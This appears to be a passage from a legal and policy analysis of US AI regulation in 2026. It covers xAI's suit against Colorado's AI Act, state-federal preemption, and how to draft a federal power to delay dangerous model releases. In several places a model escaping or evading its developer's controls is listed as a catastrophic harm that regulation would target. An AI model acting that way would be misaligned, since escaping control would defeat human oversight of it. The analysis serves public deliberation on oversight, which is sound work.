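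The charge of selective use is more serious. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan wrote that such doctrines appear as "get-out-of-text-free cards" when the majority dislikes where the text leads. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito gave critics new evidence when they voted for Trump's tariffs, having voted against the EPA's 2015 climate plan and Biden's student loan plan. The liberal justices can expect the reverse complaint, because they voted for both plans and against the tariffs. But they did not rely on the doctrine in those votes, so they have not applied it to only one president. By Sarinsky's count, Gorsuch and Barrett are the only justices who have ruled against the government in every recent major questions case.

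Defenders of the doctrine reply that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and that a member who votes for a vague emergency law has not voted for everything a later president finds in it. Roberts's point about vetoes adds a practical reason. If courts let a president claim a large power under an old statute, Congress can rarely take it back, because the president can veto the bill. If courts reject the claim, Congress can still grant the power by an ordinary vote.

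The reply is strongest for decisions that could last, such as who may release a powerful model. It is weaker when a danger develops faster than Congress can legislate, and Congress has been slow to act on AI. If a court blocks an emergency rule on dangerous models, there may be no other rule to replace it. Defenders of the doctrine can fairly say that Congress could solve this with one paragraph authorizing temporary action, and that judges should not act as if Congress had granted that authority when it has not.

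So far the doctrine has protected state AI laws at least as much as it has protected AI companies. An agency that lacks clear authority to regulate developers will also struggle to show clear authority to stop states from regulating them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported in December that a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about whether federal law should override the states.

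## Challenging and delaying state AI laws

State legislatures have enacted most of the binding safety duties on AI developers in the United States. Congress has passed no general law on AI, President Trump revoked the reporting duty that Biden ordered, and the federal framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary. California's SB 53 has bound the largest developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Other states regulate particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Connecticut enacted new laws on both AI and consumer data in 2026, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*. Companies that want fewer duties therefore have to challenge state laws, and most tools that work against a federal agency don't work against a state.

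### Why these suits rest on the Constitution

The APA governs only federal agencies. A company cannot use it to argue that a state law is badly reasoned or that legislators ignored its evidence, and a legislature does not have to give reasons at all. In federal court a challenger has two kinds of argument left:

- **The law violates the Constitution.** Companies mostly invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states.
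- **Federal law preempts it.** This argument needs a valid federal statute or regulation that conflicts with the state law or leaves no room for it. Congress has written very little on AI, and a president cannot displace a state law by executive order alone.

States are generally immune from suits in federal court, so a company challenging a state AI law sues the official who would enforce it. The company can sue before breaking the law if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. If it wins, the state usually has to pay the company's legal fees.

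A state agency's rules must also follow the state's administrative procedure law. In 1984 the Supreme Court barred federal judges from ordering state officials to obey state law, so a challenger who claims an agency violated that procedure law has to sue in state court.

### Colorado's 2024 Act and xAI's suit

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, while expressing "reservations" about it. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. Developers and businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses also had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact. Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

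Within a month, in June 2024, Polis, state Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In August 2025, legislators delayed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, without changing its requirements.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the Act was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quoted Weiser calling the bill "really problematic". That was embarrassing for the defendant, though a law can be bad policy and still be constitutional. The company made four main arguments:

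- **Speech.** Colorado would force xAI to change what Grok tells people about contested subjects such as racial justice. The state could reply that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, and that a credit score is not much like an opinion.
- **Interstate commerce.** The Act protected any Colorado resident, so it could reach a decision made in another state by a company with no office in Colorado. This claim is weaker than it was a few years ago. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of them.
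- **Vagueness.** The legislature had not properly defined terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and had left the attorney general to explain them in rules.
- **Equal protection.** The Act exempted some efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI called official approval of discrimination. The exemption was narrower than that phrase suggests. It covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, a limit that the introduction to the complaint leaves out.

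The federal government asked to join the suit on April 24. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public. A company that wants the Justice Department's support therefore has good reason to make an equal protection claim, even a weak one.

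The Justice Department (2026) objected to the diversity exemption and also argued that the Act compelled discrimination, because a business that had to prevent unintended disparities would adjust its system until the results for different groups matched. This argument applies beyond AI. American employers have faced suits over unintended disparities in hiring since 1971, and they too have to watch their results by race and sex. A judge who accepted the argument would have trouble explaining why that part of federal employment law is valid.

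### How the suit and the rules delay each other

Also on April 24, the three parties asked the court to pause the case. Weiser stated that he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished, StateScoop (2026) reported. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, has three main terms:

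1. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
2. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.
3. All other deadlines wait for the ruling.

The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same legislative session.

As a result, the court cannot rule until xAI files its request, xAI can wait for the final rules, and the state cannot enforce anything until the court has ruled. There is a sound legal reason to wait for the rules, since they may define the words that xAI calls vague and a judge might have found an earlier challenge premature. But an attorney general who is slow to finish the rules also delays enforcement.

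If Weiser adopted the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI would have until January 28 to file. If the judge ruled four months later, on May 28, the state could act only on violations after June 11, more than five months after the law took effect.

The order gives more protection than an ordinary pause, because Colorado can never penalize violations that occur during the protected period, even if xAI loses. The protection may also extend to every business in the state. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) described the agreement as one not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order's ban on enforcement names no company. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) read it as halting enforcement altogether. If the state had opposed an injunction and lost, the judge would probably have had to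 limit it to xAI under *Trump v. CASA*.

The company won all this without proving its claims because Weiser, the defendant, was willing to wait. Waiting let him avoid defending a law he had criticized while legislators rewrote it. No one in the case represented the job applicants and borrowers the Act was meant to protect, and no consumer group had joined by mid-November. A group that wants to prevent such an agreement has to ask to intervene within days of the complaint.

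### The replacement law

Legislators had not introduced a bill to amend the Act when xAI sued. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions* dates the first step on the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, to May 1, a week after the Justice Department joined the suit. The legislature passed it on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14. The suit probably hurried legislators, but they also faced the end of the session and the Act's June 30 start date, and businesses had complained about the Act for two years. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time with the first one, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

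The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a business must tell people when it uses AI to materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must describe the AI's role within 30 days. That person can ask the business to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Developers must tell their business customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

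The diversity exemption is also gone, so most of what each of the Justice Department's two arguments challenged is no longer in the law. xAI may also have trouble showing that the new law applies to it. The law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. But xAI's complaint said that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. Those statements helped establish standing in April, but they could make it harder for xAI to claim the exemption later.

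The new law requires the attorney general to adopt certain rules by January 1, 2027, and takes effect on that date even if he hasn't finished them, although the federal order would still block enforcement. Davis Polk says the law takes effect then only if the rules are finished, but the statute contains no such condition. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

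Colorado has moved quickly on the rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, officials took informal suggestions until July 13, proposed rules on August 11 and held a hearing on October 26. They had promised a revised draft by September 23 but dated it October 6. Any member of the public had five days after the proposal's publication to demand a cost-benefit analysis. This is one of several points at which state procedure gives opponents a chance to slow a rule.

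Business groups mainly asked for more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw fairly objected that this statement does not bind the department later. Weiser's second and last term ends in January, and his successor will decide how to enforce the law and how hard to defend it. EPIC and two allied groups asked for stronger rules instead.

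### Executive Order 14365

The Justice Department's intervention fit into a campaign that Trump began on December 11, 2025, with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he asked the FCC and the FTC to help displace state AI laws and gave instructions on lawsuits, federal money and legislation.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
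|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | A task force, and the department's intervention in Colorado |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished on April 29 |
| The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026, for the policy notice | Could not work without the list |
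| Other agencies consider similar conditions on grants | None | No state is known to have lost a grant |
| White House advisers propose a federal law that overrides state ones | None | A legislative framework in March 2026, which Congress has not enacted |

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls the Colorado intervention the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order. That may overstate the task force's role, as Cooper and colleagues note that the department's press release did not mention it. They also note that the complaint did not mention the Act's effects on other states. The order had listed interstate commerce and preemption first among the possible grounds, but the department relied only on equal protection. It could not have used that argument against a typical AI safety law, which does not concern discrimination.

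The order's broadband condition involved more money than any of its other instructions. Congress created a $42 billion program in 2021 to extend internet service, and states expected to spend part of the money on things other than networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold that part, as far as the law allowed, from states with laws on the department's list. Congress had not mentioned AI in the program's terms, and the Supreme Court has long required conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. A state that lost funds could sue the department under the APA, which allows suits by states but not against them.

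The campaign may have deterred legislators who feared losing money, but nobody can count the bills they decided not to propose. It did not stop Connecticut's AI law or Colorado's second attempt at one.

### The California Chamber of Commerce and seven months of delay

Colorado's attorney general agreed to wait, but in California a business group had to get its delay from a judge, and it relied on the state's statute. The 2020 ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency required it to finish its rules by July 1, 2022, and to start enforcing them a year later. The agency finished its first set of rules, which did not cover AI, on March 29, 2023, almost nine months late. It still planned to start enforcement on July 1, 2023.

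The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day in Sacramento. It argued that voters had meant to give businesses a year to prepare, so the agency should not benefit from being late. On June 30, 2023, one day before enforcement was due to begin, the trial judge agreed and barred the agency from enforcing any rule until a year after that rule became final. The agency therefore could not enforce the first set until March 29, 2024.

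A state appeals court reversed the order on February 9, 2024. It held that the measure set an enforcement date but did not guarantee businesses a year between the final rules and that date. A business harmed by late rules could have asked a court to order the agency to act faster.

The chamber lost the case but still got a little over seven months of delay, more than four fifths of what the trial judge had ordered. Its members kept that benefit because an appeals court cannot give an agency back the time it has lost. A trade association can therefore gain from a doubtful argument if the agency has missed dates set by statute and a trial judge accepts the argument before the deadline.

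The trial judge's reading would also have covered the later rules on automated decisions, protecting businesses until September 2026, a year after those rules received final approval. By commenting, businesses got the agency to give them until January 1, 2027, longer than the chamber's lawsuit would have won them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

No company or federal agency appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even though both laws are closer to the center of the argument over AI safety than Colorado's. They apply in full to only a handful of developers, most of which had already published safety frameworks and tested their models. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. For a company like that, the damage to its reputation from suing over a duty to describe its safety work would outweigh the expense of complying. A leaked draft of Trump's December order criticized SB 53, but the signed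 version named only Colorado's law.

A challenger would probably start with the First Amendment. Courts usually let governments require companies to publish plain facts about their products, and a list of safety tests looks factual. But in 2024 the federal appeals court in San Francisco, which covers California, blocked parts of two state laws that required internet companies to report on harmful content. The judges thought those laws made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could say the same about having to assess "catastrophic risk", which experts disagree about. The state's best answer is that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods and describe them in its own words.

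xAI is already testing a related question. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the case was before the same appeals court in April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues. A win for xAI there would encourage a suit against SB 53, at least against the parts that require publication. The company seems willing to go on suing alone. In July it challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reported.

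The interstate commerce argument would be stronger against New York than against California. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which can clearly regulate companies based there. New York would have to justify regulating models that companies train and test elsewhere. The 2023 pork decision would help New York, as would the similarity of the two laws, because a developer that already complies with California's law would face little extra burden.

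### One national standard or many state laws

Polis, a Democrat, gave the usual argument for a national standard when he signed the 2024 Act. He worried that a "patchwork" of state rules would hamper innovation and competition. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions show what he meant. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
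| **Who must comply** | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above thresholds such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| **How much the software must matter** | More than a minimal factor that affects the outcome | It must substantially replace human judgment |
| **Insurance and public benefits** | Covered | Not covered |
| **Main remedy** | Correction of data and human review after a bad outcome | Usually a right to opt out beforehand, or a human appeal |

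If a recruiter studies a software ranking before choosing whom to interview, the employer could fall under Colorado's rules but not California's. A large company can build a separate system for each state, but a small one may stop using the software in both, even where it would have been fairer than the recruiter. A large state's rules can also become national in practice, although nobody outside the state voted for them.

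One argument for state AI laws is that no national standard exists to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and many of the ban's critics objected that Congress was offering nothing in return. One of the Colorado bill's sponsors said people who lose a job or home because of software "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Another argument is that states can correct their mistakes faster than Congress does. Colorado replaced an unpopular law within two years, though the law protected nobody during that time.

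The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is much stronger for hiring and lending software than for frontier safety. Thousands of ordinary businesses use hiring software, and the states' definitions differ. Only a few very rich companies train frontier models, and New York copied much of California's law. A federal standard could still work better than state laws, since federal agencies have classified information and testing staff that no state can match. But if Congress or a court displaced the state laws first, developers would have almost no binding safety duties until a federal standard arrived. California's SB 53 already lets state officials accept a developer's compliance with a federal incident reporting rule in place of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

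## Writing an AI safety rule that can survive in court

California and New York wrote their safety duties into statutes, so no developer can argue that an agency invented them. A lasting federal rule would probably also have to start with a statute. How hard the rule is to overturn would then depend largely on wording that legislators chose years earlier.

### Choices to make before anyone sues

The statute should give the power to a named official rather than the president, whose decisions the APA does not cover. The official's department should also know the subject. In 2015 the Supreme Court doubted that Congress would have left a major question about health insurance subsidies to the tax agency, which had no expertise in health insurance. For AI the obvious choice is the secretary of commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. A department led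 by one secretary also doesn't need a quorum, which the Federal Election Commission lost in 2025. But a secretary answers to the president, so the statute has to guard against favoritism.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge decides what an undefined term means unless Congress told an agency to define it. The statute should therefore list the terms the secretary may define, such as "frontier model" and "safety incident". A vague term causes problems even before a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

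New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* also recommends clear definitions, but it would have Congress partly restore Chevron by statute as well. It is safer for Congress to list the specific terms an agency may define. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that kind of grant in *Loper Bright*, while a general order that courts defer to agencies would start a dispute over whether Congress may tell judges how to interpret laws.

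Congress can also give an agency too much discretion, since the Constitution requires it to provide an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The test is lenient, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court used it to uphold the FCC's fund for rural and low-income phone service, though three justices dissented. A short list of factors that the secretary must consider would satisfy the test with little downside.

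Congress does not have to justify its laws, but findings help if a judge suspects that the case falls under the major questions doctrine. If the statute records that Congress expected the secretary to hold back dangerous models, a developer can hardly argue that Congress didn't mean to grant that power. Requiring the agency to make findings is riskier, because a challenger can attack each one. Hegseth lost the California case partly because the law required him to determine that milder measures were not available, and he only asserted that they weren't. A drafter should require only the few agency findings that really protect developers.

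A rule can face new suits for decades if its statute sets no deadline, because under *Corner Post* the six-year limit starts at each plaintiff's injury. The statute can require that every challenge go to one appeals court within 60 days. It also has to bar companies from contesting the rule's validity later, when the government enforces it. In the 2025 *McLaughlin* case, the Supreme Court let a trial judge reconsider an FCC interpretation that only appeals courts could review directly, because the statute did not clearly forbid it. In 2024 the Court held that the securities regulator could not seek fines for fraud before its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury, so an AI statute should let the agency seek fines in federal court.

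A deadline has little effect unless the statute says what happens when the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI runs late. An understaffed CAISI would then review very little. Under a 1984 hazardous waste law, by contrast, companies could no longer bury the waste if the EPA missed its deadlines for treatment standards, which gave industry a reason to want the standards on time. That approach works well when an agency is late issuing a rule. But an order holding up a single model's release should lapse if the agency misses its deadline, because otherwise the agency could block the product by doing nothing.

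A severability clause is meant to keep the rest of a law or rule in force if a court strikes down one part. The EPA's ozone plan had one, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan because the agency had not explained why the remaining parts still made sense. An agency should write that explanation when it issues the rule. The statute should also specify which records are public, since a blanket exemption like California's can keep even the date of an incident secret.

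### One clause in two versions

Suppose Congress wants the Commerce Department to be able to hold back a dangerous model. A hurried drafter might write:

> The Secretary of Commerce may take appropriate action to prevent the release of artificial intelligence that threatens public safety.

A longer version grants less power and is much harder to overturn:

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to delay or suspend the release of a covered model for up to 30 days. The Secretary must first find, on written evidence, that release would create a substantial risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and that a milder measure would not be enough. (b) A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may by rule change this number or add a measure of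 capability, after considering test results, the cost of computing and the burden on small developers. The Secretary must review the definition every year. (c) The Secretary must give the developer the reasons and evidence with the order, summarizing anything classified, and must answer the developer's reply within 10 days. (d) The Secretary may extend the order once, by 60 days. The Secretary must persuade the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to allow any longer delay. (e) The developer may challenge an order in that court within 60 days. The court must apply section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. No court may review the order in an enforcement case. (f) The Secretary must publish the developer's name, the dates, the kind of danger and the legal basis within 7 days of the order. (g) If a court strikes down any part of this section, the rest remains in force.

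| Test | Short clause | Long clause |
|---|---|---|
| ***Loper Bright*** | "Appropriate" leaves the secretary some discretion, but a judge decides what counts as a release or a threat | The judge checks that the secretary stayed inside the listed limits |
| **Major questions** | Might support an order against one model; would probably not support a licensing system | Congress named the power, the dangers and the time limit, so the challenge should fail |
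| **Arbitrary and capricious** | No required findings, so officials may keep a thin record and lose on it | The secretary has to prove two findings, but has to assemble the evidence before acting |

The short clause has some chance in court because it plainly lets the secretary stop some releases, but it doesn't limit that power. The same words could be read to cover a spam filter or to allow a permanent approval system for every chatbot, and a judge deciding whether the case raises a major question will look at how far that reading could go.

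The events of June 2026 are a fair test of the long clause. Anthropic had already released its models when Lutnick's letter arrived, so a power only to "delay" release would not have covered them. The government kept its controls for 18 days, well within the 30-day limit. Under the clause, Lutnick would not have needed export law, but he would have had to hand over his evidence and answer Anthropic's reply that other companies' models shared the same weaknesses. If that was true, suspending one company's product would have done little for safety, and a court would have expected him to explain the suspension.

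The law already contains quick powers like this. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to temporarily put a new drug under the strictest controls to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in 1991. The Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency safety orders without notice, and it used one to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. In June 2026 Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on that agency.

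The harm threshold in the long clause follows a confidential draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. That draft would let the government block a model only for a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of similar size, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The long clause deliberately omits "imminent". In a 1996 case about contaminated soil, the Supreme Court held that a danger is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately, though its effects may come later. A developer would argue that no danger is imminent until somebody is trying to build the weapon. By then, a company that had published its model's weights could not take them back.

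Even with the long clause, the government would face risks in court. The developer could challenge the test that produced the evidence, or claim that an order against release restrains speech. The clause would also miss a model that helps criminals steal $900 million. Legislators could cover such a model by lowering the dollar threshold, but each reduction would expand the government's power and slightly strengthen the major questions argument against it.

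### Which of the 2026 proposals need a new law

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Government agencies or outside organizations they license would run mandatory tests, and evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

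| Proposal | What existing law could support | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Reports to the Commerce Department under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, with some legal risk; FTC suits over false claims | A duty to carry out the assessment in the first place |
| Outside testing | Voluntary tests, as under Executive Order 14409; conditions in federal contracts | Compulsory tests of models sold to the public |
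| Embedded evaluators | Private agreements, such as Anthropic's with the evaluator METR | Compulsory access |
| Power to block training or release | Export licenses for foreign access | Any block inside the United States |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Nothing convincing | The whole requirement |

Current law probably doesn't let the government require AI companies to slow down now. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that the government could do this with little preparation, but a reader replied that "There is no law that lets anyone do this." The best candidate is the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for the national defense, which an official might try to use to allocate computing power. But before using that power to control the general distribution of a material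 in the market, the president must find the material scarce, critical and essential to defense. A model that a company wants to sell to everyone would not fit that description well.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies raises a constitutional problem that the other proposals mostly avoid. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervision as a condition of their charters, which AI developers don't have. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer objects. The Court exempts a few closely regulated industries, which it listed in 2015 as liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. A statute could make access a condition of a license, or let a company ask a judge to rule before evaluators enter. Simply ordering companies to admit evaluators would invite a lawsuit that the government might well lose.

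The waiting period would be easier to defend if Congress wrote the number of days itself. Merger law is a good precedent. Since the 1970s, companies planning large mergers have had to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can lengthen the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to stop the deal. Nobody can challenge the 30 days as arbitrary under the APA, because the APA does not apply to Congress.

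An agency that chose the length of the waiting period would have to justify it, and one forecast could make that harder. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If an agency used that argument to justify a 60-day rule, a developer would submit the much shorter estimate to the docket, and safety groups could cite the same figures to ask for a longer wait. The forecast rests on guesses about how AI research speeds up, so an agency could reasonably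 reject it, but it would have to explain why.

The statute would also need a workable trigger, since companies update their models constantly and could split one large advance into several small ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would apply the wait only to a "significantly more capable" model, and he credited OpenAI with a new yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Congress should let the secretary choose a yardstick by rule rather than name one in the statute. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors, which, if correct, is a fair argument for binding all companies at once.

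Two quieter drafting questions could matter as much as the waiting period:

- **State laws.** Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. His own company's October draft would have preempted some state AI laws, and the House draft discussed below would go further.
- **Lawsuits by victims.** Amodei also wrote that compliance with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The statute has to say so. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state lawsuits over it, because Congress had put a preemption clause in the device law. A developer whose model has passed a federal test will look for similar words.

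### Keeping a threshold up to date

Legislators can reduce the risk of lawsuits by defining an agency's authority in detail instead of granting it broadly, but the details become outdated. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can now get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model below that threshold may soon be as dangerous as one above it was when the law passed.

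SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so developers can't avoid its threshold by shifting computing to fine-tuning. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act also sets its computing and revenue thresholds in the statute, and a regulator cannot change them unless legislators gave it that power. Both states chose the approach least open to challenge in court. As a result, a developer that trains a very dangerous small model next year would owe neither state a safety framework or incident reports.

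On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject, but until then California and New York could not update their own laws, even if those laws became outdated.

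Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the draft as prohibiting states from "crafting or enforcing" laws that target the development of AI models. If the bill's text matches that summary, the ban may be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held in 2018, in a case about sports betting, that Congress cannot order a state legislature not to pass a law. Congress can only give private companies rights or duties that override state law, so the ban should instead say that no developer has to comply with such a law. The bill should also define "development", or judges will have to decide whether the term covers a duty to report an incident after release.

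In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would place a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary might also get power to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps against harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Phrases like "most advanced" and "reasonable steps" don't go out of date, but developers would ask judges to interpret them, so the bill would need to say who defines them. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

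Anthropic's October draft uses deaths and dollars, rather than computing figures, to define the government's power to block. Deaths and dollars do not go out of date, but the draft's list of dangers might. The list covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, so the government could not use the power against a new kind of danger until Congress amended the law.

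The long clause above is an attempt to combine the methods. Congress fixes the power, the dangers and the time limits, which should change slowly, and the secretary keeps the technical definition current. But changing the number by ordinary rulemaking could take a year. Congress could let the secretary change it by an interim rule that takes effect at once and expires after a year unless the department has taken comments and answered them. With that authority in the statute, the department would not have to persuade a court that it had "good cause" to rush, as agencies do today.

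### Do the courts slow safety rules or make them last?

New Lines argues that the end of Chevron will significantly hinder AI regulation. Judges who are not experts now decide what technical laws mean, Congress lacks the knowledge to draft precisely, and companies can sue over every gap in the law. Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects because several generations of models can come out during a two-year court case, so a developer may win by prolonging the dispute. On this view, a safety agency should be able to act before a court decides whether its statute allows the action.

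The opposite view is that the courts are pushing important rules into legislation, where they will last. A new president can drop or reverse what earlier officials did without Congress, as happened to Biden's reporting duty and the net neutrality rules. Only Congress can repeal a duty it has enacted, and companies can plan for it. People who fear the government as well as the developers have another reason to prefer legislation, since the June letter showed how much an official can do with an old law and no published standard.

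The second view is stronger on the law. Congress has enough technical knowledge to write the long clause. It has to decide who may act, against which dangers, for how long and before which court, and it can leave the science to the secretary.

The first view is stronger on the politics. Between June and November 2026, members of Congress, Anthropic and Amodei produced at least five outlines or drafts of frontier AI legislation, and Congress enacted none of them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes one, on "catastrophic" risks, by the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte and Trahan draft within hours of its release. The new Congress that meets in January may be more eager to legislate, but it will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
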